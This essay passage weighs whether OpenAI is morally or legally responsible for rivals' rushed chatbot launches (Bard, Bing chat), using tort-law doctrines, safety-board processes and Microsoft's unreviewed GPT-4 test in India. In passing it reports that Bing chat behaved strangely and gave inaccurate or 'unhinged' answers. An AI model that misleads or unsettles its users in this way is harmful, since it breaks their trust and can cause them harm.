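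OpenAI had fairly good reasons to release a chatbot. It wanted feedback that would improve its next model, and ChatGPT proved useful to millions of people. Altman has also argued that the safest way to develop AI is to release it gradually, so that society has time to adapt and developers can learn from experience. This is a reasonable defence of releasing a weaker model before a stronger one. But society gets less time to adapt if each release makes other companies hurry, so anyone who relies on this argument has to take the risk of a race seriously.

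These were good reasons to release a chatbot at some point, but they don't explain the hurry. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Executives changed the plan partly because they wanted to release a chatbot before a competitor did. That is a weak reason to give staff two weeks to release a product that some of them thought unfinished. If the launch was wrong because it was rushed, though, the danger was mainly to ChatGPT's own users, so under the scope-of-risk rule that wrong would not make OpenAI answerable for Bard.

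OpenAI probably would not have helped much by keeping to its original plan, though a critic could say it should have done so because of what its rivals might do. The chatbots it meant to release with GPT-4 would have been more capable than ChatGPT and might have alarmed Google even more. Microsoft was preparing to launch Bing chat in any case. Google would have gained two or three months, and if Sundar Pichai was right that it was only a few months from launching a chatbot, it might have used that time to finish its checks. But it might equally have carried on as it had for the previous two years, and then rushed in the spring.

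So the chance of a careless response was probably too small, and the benefit of waiting too uncertain, to make it wrong for OpenAI to launch in November. There is a stronger case against how OpenAI made the decision. It had warned about races for four years, then changed its plans for fear of a competitor, apparently without asking how its own launch would affect other companies. It would deserve some blame for that even if nobody had responded. To blame OpenAI for the rush as well, a critic would have to show that asking the question would have led it to do something that made Google more careful.

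### The second "code red"

The claim that OpenAI is to blame because it could foresee the rush also seems to prove too much. If foreseeability makes OpenAI responsible for Google's scramble in 2022, it also makes Google responsible for OpenAI's in 2025. Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, he put off other projects, including plans for advertising, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

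If blame depended only on foreseeability, Google would be more to blame for how rivals responded to Gemini 3 than OpenAI is for how they responded to ChatGPT, which is hard to believe. In November 2022 nobody had seen how a large technology company would respond to a hugely popular chatbot. By the time of Gemini 3, companies had been responding to each other's models for three years, and Quartz compared the frequent changes of leader to musical chairs. Google also released Gemini 3 in products with billions of users on the first day, whereas OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview.

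The blame would not stop with Google either. By August 2026 OpenAI was reorganising to catch up with Anthropic, and had begun closing its video app and web browser to put more resources into its coding tool, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Anthropic would then be to blame for that. It might even be to blame for ChatGPT, since some people suspect that Anthropic was the competitor Altman hoped to beat in 2022. That would be absurd, because Anthropic was deliberately holding its chatbot back at the time.

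Someone who rejects the fixed-sum view could accept part of this. They can consistently blame OpenAI for Google's haste and Google for OpenAI's, and perhaps all the companies in a race are to blame for keeping it going. The comparison is also imperfect, because there is no good evidence that OpenAI lowered its standards in December 2025, whereas Google seems to have lowered its own in 2023. But if OpenAI had lowered its standards, most of us would blame OpenAI, and we would want to know what was wrong with releasing Gemini 3 before we blamed Google too.

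A critic can reply that the first company to enter a market is in a special position. Before ChatGPT, several companies had chatbots that they were reluctant to release, and each could wait because the others were waiting too. OpenAI ended that wait by launching ChatGPT. Google's launch of Gemini 3 in 2025 only sped up an existing race a little, so it made less difference than OpenAI's launch did in 2022.

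This reply is partly right, but being first also affects what a company can foresee. The first entrant may make the most difference, but it has the least evidence about how others will respond, whereas later entrants have plenty. On this reply, then, OpenAI is more responsible for starting the race but also has a better excuse for not expecting it.

OpenAI was also not quite first, since Meta had released its chatbot Blenderbot months earlier. Google did not declare a code red in response. If releasing a chatbot to the public was wrong because it might start a race, then Meta did wrong before OpenAI did, and escaped blame only because its chatbot was dull. OpenAI differed in that people liked its product, and it would be perverse to blame a company for that.

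The critic also replies that OpenAI had warned about races and so knew better than most companies what it was risking. This is a good answer to anyone who says OpenAI could not have imagined a decline in safety standards. But we should be careful about treating the warning as a reason for extra blame. If we blame companies that discuss a danger in public more than companies that never think about it, companies will learn to keep quiet. A reasonable AI developer would have considered the danger of a race whether or not it had published a charter.

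A promise would be different, because it can create a duty that other companies don't have. OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No rival project was known to be that close in November 2022, and OpenAI had not promised to keep a chatbot off the market until its competitors were ready.

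## Was Microsoft independent of OpenAI?

OpenAI had to guess how Google would respond to ChatGPT, but it was helping Microsoft build a chatbot. That help matters because Hart and Honoré's rule doesn't protect an initiator who acts in concert with the later decider, either by sharing a plan or by knowingly giving substantial help.

Google was plainly independent in this sense. It built Bard on its own model, without OpenAI's money or advice, and launched it to compete with OpenAI's product. Microsoft, by contrast, had funded much of OpenAI's work, Bing chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, and Altman stood beside Nadella at the unveiling. Mollman reported that when the chatbot misbehaved, Microsoft and OpenAI both tried to reassure the public. The partnership is a much stronger basis for holding OpenAI responsible for Bing chat than the release of ChatGPT.

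### Money, licences and dates

Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and January 2023. In return it got a financial stake and an "exclusive" licence to sell products that use OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell its own. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella described these terms in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

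Leaders of both companies spoke of a common purpose. In a June 2023 interview with Wired, summarised in Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream*, Nadella called Microsoft and OpenAI "two independent companies deeply partnered to go after one goal". In February 2021, while negotiating the second investment, Altman emailed Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The email is among more than 200 court documents that GeekWire examined. Musk's lawyers selected many of them to support his case, so the documents may make the partnership look more commercial than it was.

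Journalists disagreed about how far Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Fortune (2023) wrote that under the January deal Altman's team would "effectively have to hand over control of OpenAI to Microsoft" for a time. According to Engadget, the Wall Street Journal called the arrangement an "open relationship", in which Microsoft had a lot of influence but not complete control. The formal terms fit the Journal's description better. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. It had an effective veto over "major decisions", but the examples in a 2019 OpenAI memo are mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure, not launch dates. Nadella's testimony suggests a somewhat wider right, covering decisions that affected how Microsoft could sell the technology.

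Microsoft's informal influence was considerable. According to Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, Altman told employees in 2022 that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would start charging users. Altman asked which date he preferred, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". Such an investor is hard to refuse, but the prospect of $10 billion doesn't excuse OpenAI for going along with Bing if the threat to Google's search business doesn't excuse Google for launching Bard.

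On launch dates, the two partners behaved more like rivals. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), though two of OpenAI's own directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, say they got less. Microsoft then launched Bing chat after OpenAI had reportedly advised it to go slower. The companies shared a plan to put OpenAI's model into a search engine, but they don't seem to have agreed to rush it, and the rush is what critics object to.

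### Could OpenAI have held GPT-4 back?

OpenAI showed Microsoft its new model in the summer of 2022. It is unclear whether the licence obliged OpenAI to hand over a model it considered unfinished, or allowed it to take one back. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's technology on its own servers, so by that winter OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model just by declining to send it.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint procedure for deciding whether a model was ready. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft said the two companies had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and the board reviewed the documents. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished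 product, where it could add protections such as filters.

On this account, OpenAI had a say about GPT-4, while Microsoft alone decided whether Bing chat was ready. It isn't clear that either company could block a release by itself. But Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times in 2024, in a story the NZ Herald reprinted, that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved the early 2023 release. It is odd that he mentioned a predecessor if the board's processes dated from 2021, though the companies may have changed its name or form. If he was right about the approval, and OpenAI also had members on that earlier body, then OpenAI helped to approve Bing chat.

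OpenAI could also have resisted less formally. Altman was exchanging texts with Nadella in the weeks before the launch and could easily have asked him to wait. He could also have stayed away from the unveiling. That would have been awkward two weeks after Microsoft's investment, but it is hard to believe the licence required him to appear.

### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly and warned it against adding the model to Bing without further training. OpenAI was especially worried that the chatbot would give inaccurate or unhinged answers, according to an Ars Technica article that HKCERT reposted. Engadget dates the warning to early 2023, which would leave at most five weeks before the launch. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on "rumors or speculation", according to TheWrap's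 *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the Journal. Its sources may have had a motive, because Bing chat's behavior was widely known by June and people at OpenAI would have wanted the public to know they had expected it. Still, the warning fits OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI kept working on GPT-4's safety until it released the model in mid-March, five weeks after Microsoft had released a version of it to the public.

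In the Wired interview, Nadella defended the launch with the same argument Kevin Scott had used. He said that even after a lot of safety work, "we couldn't do all the alignment in the lab" (alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend). Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, had said much the same in February: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Mehdi's remark as an example of a company testing its products on the public.

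Microsoft had done some testing in the lab. Its statement for the summit describes extensive attempts, together with OpenAI, to make the model misbehave, followed by numerous rounds of similar tests on Bing chat itself. It also released the chatbot gradually. But Nadella's argument is about faults that nobody can find without the public's help, whereas OpenAI had reportedly told Microsoft which faults to expect and that more training would help.

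The warning helps OpenAI in one way, because it means Microsoft's choice was informed. Microsoft had heard about the danger from the people who built the model and went ahead anyway, so the decision was clearly its own. The warning is also evidence that OpenAI didn't share the wish to hurry.

But it also shows that OpenAI foresaw the trouble, which critics have found hard to show in Google's case. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that the brakes on a hired van need another week's work, then hands him the keys anyway, knowing he will drive it to a school fair. If the van hits somebody, the warning makes the driver's conduct worse, but it hardly clears the mechanic, because the people at the fair never heard it, just as the people who signed up for Bing chat never heard OpenAI's warning.

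OpenAI could reply that it had given Microsoft access to its technology in the summer and couldn't withdraw it. This is a good reply if the licence really did prevent withdrawal, though it doesn't explain why Altman helped to present the result. If OpenAI uses the warning to show that it opposed the hurry, it also admits that it knew about the danger. If the Journal's sources were wrong and OpenAI never objected, it can more easily claim ignorance, but it can't claim to have opposed the hurry.

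### The test in India

OpenAI may have had another reason to expect carelessness from Microsoft. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 before the joint safety board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in May 2026. She didn't think this model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The New Yorker had reported the same lapse in April.

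Microsoft was slow to acknowledge any of this, and didn't at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, as Semafor complained in 2023. Shaw denied that Microsoft had used GPT-4 there, but the company may have dropped that denial earlier than Madhyamam reports. The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted a revised New York Times story in which Shaw "initially denied" the claims, which suggests that Microsoft had already backed down in 2024.

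Accounts differ over who at OpenAI objected to the test, and when. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that, from what he had heard, the safety board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely. The board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article says that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. None of the other accounts mentions such advice. If OpenAI did give it, it is strange that the board learned of the test only from reports about Bing, unless the people who objected never told it. The summary may have confused the test with the worldwide launch, which OpenAI reportedly warned against.

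What Altman knew about the test is also uncertain. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leaders were not told of it at the time, but also that Altman failed to mention it at a board meeting, which suggests he knew. McCauley heard about it informally after the meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also blames him for not telling the board. It says that in the winter of 2022 he told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. TechCrunch counts the Indian test among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss him in November 2023.

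If OpenAI learned of the test only afterwards, Microsoft acted alone and OpenAI isn't to blame for it. But once OpenAI knew, it had evidence that the chatbot behaved strangely and that its partner would skip a review. It never had such evidence about Google. A careful supplier would have insisted on a thorough review before the worldwide launch, and would have wanted to know why the first one hadn't happened. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was instead "kind of completely ignored".

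This criticism assumes that OpenAI knew about the test before February 2023. Kokotajlo's account implies that it did, but he had the story second-hand.

Even a harmless test can do damage if nobody objects when it skips review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that "what matters is the process issue". Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, according to Piedmont Exedra, but on this point he was surely right. Critics say that weakened safety habits are one of the main harms of the rush, and here OpenAI seems to have tolerated a partner's bad habit before the rush began.

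### The law on helping with another person's wrong

Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts describes three ways someone can be liable for harm that another person does to a third.

1. He acts wrongfully in concert with the other person, or as part of a common design.
2. He knows that the other person is breaching a duty and gives him substantial help or encouragement.
3. He gives substantial help towards a wrongful result, and his own conduct, considered separately, breaches a duty to the victim.

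Delaware's Supreme Court applied the first idea to racing drivers in *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968). Two young men were racing when one lost control and hit an oncoming car, injuring the people in it. The other driver, Bierczynski, stopped without touching the car. The court upheld the damages against him because people who race on a highway encourage each other's dangerous driving, and each is liable for harm the other causes to outsiders. Unlike the driver who died in *Root*, the victims had not joined the race.

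It doesn't follow that OpenAI and Google were partners as well, even though the case shows that rivals can act in concert. Racing on a public road is wrong whoever wins, but offering a competing product usually isn't. OpenAI also never agreed to race Google, and it hardly expected anybody to follow when it launched ChatGPT.

The comparison with racing drivers works better for Bing chat, because OpenAI and Microsoft took part in the same launch. If GPT-4 was ready for the public and the only problem was how Microsoft handled it, OpenAI took part in something that was harmless in itself. If the model needed more training first, as OpenAI reportedly believed, the launch itself was dangerous, and OpenAI would be like a driver who says the road is too wet but races anyway.

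The second kind of liability requires knowledge, and the order of events favours OpenAI. Its most important help was sharing the model in the summer of 2022, months before the reported warning, when it may have had no reason to expect a careless launch. Once it did have reason to expect one, it helped much less, and some of that help, such as testing the model, was meant to make Bing chat safer. A critic can answer that OpenAI continued to supply the model by leaving it with Microsoft, which is fair if OpenAI could have taken it back. OpenAI may also have thought, as business partners often do, that the launch was unwise but wronged nobody.

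The US Supreme Court considered what a supplier has to know and want to count as aiding a customer's crime in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gunmakers for helping dealers to sell guns illegally to people who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they helped somebody to break the laws on gun sales. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help. The gunmakers may have known that some dealers broke the law, and they could have done more to prevent it, but a company aids a crime only if it wants the crime to succeed. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the companies assisted.

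OpenAI's aims resembled the gunmakers'. It hoped Bing chat would do well but didn't want it to upset or mislead people, and it apparently argued for more training to prevent this. But OpenAI was much less remote than the gunmakers, who sold mostly through wholesalers to a great many dealers, most of them law-abiding. OpenAI gave an unreleased model to one company and helped test it for a particular product, so it couldn't claim not to know which customer might cause trouble.

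Kagan was also applying a rule about crimes, and requiring that a helper want the wrong to succeed seems too strict for moral blame. We blame a man who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk, even though he wants his friend to get home safely. American courts can hold him liable for "negligent entrustment". Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who supplies a thing is liable for the resulting harm if he has reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way, even if he doesn't share the recipient's purpose.

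Under this rule, as under the third kind of liability in section 876, the fault lies in the supplier's own conduct. This describes OpenAI's position better than the idea of a shared plan does. But the usual cases involve children, drunks and people with terrible driving records. Microsoft was one of the largest software companies in the world and had its own experts and review, so OpenAI could normally have trusted it to be careful. The test in India matters because it gave OpenAI a reason to stop assuming this.

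### Provocation or supply?

Suppose that Ana supplies mushrooms to a third stallholder, Carla, in return for a share of the takings. She tells Carla that the mushrooms need another day of checking. Carla puts them in a soup the next morning, and Ana stands next to her stall, calling customers over. If those customers fall ill, we would begin by asking why Ana let Carla have the mushrooms and what she was doing at Carla's stall, not whether the queue at Ana's own stall had made Carla envious.

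OpenAI's responsibility for Bing chat comes mainly from helping Microsoft build it. Microsoft was already working on a chatbot when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's release sped up the launch by a few weeks at most, whereas the product was built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's free choice doesn't clear OpenAI of blame. Even Kadish, who denied that we cause other people's choices, thought that we can be to blame for helping people carry them out.

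If the Journal's report is accurate, OpenAI deserves some blame for Bing chat. Handing over the model in the summer was probably reasonable. Altman's promotion of a launch that his company considered premature is harder to justify, as is OpenAI's apparent failure to insist on a proper review after India. Microsoft's fault was more serious, because it chose the date, ran the final review and disregarded both its own ethicists and OpenAI. But if OpenAI did not warn Microsoft, and the joint board properly examined and approved the model, OpenAI did little more than supply a competent company in good faith.

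None of this makes OpenAI a supplier of Bard. If OpenAI was wrong to help Microsoft launch early, it was because of the danger to people who would use Bing. The people who asked Bard about scuba diving were relying on Google's model, which OpenAI did not help build and could not hold back.
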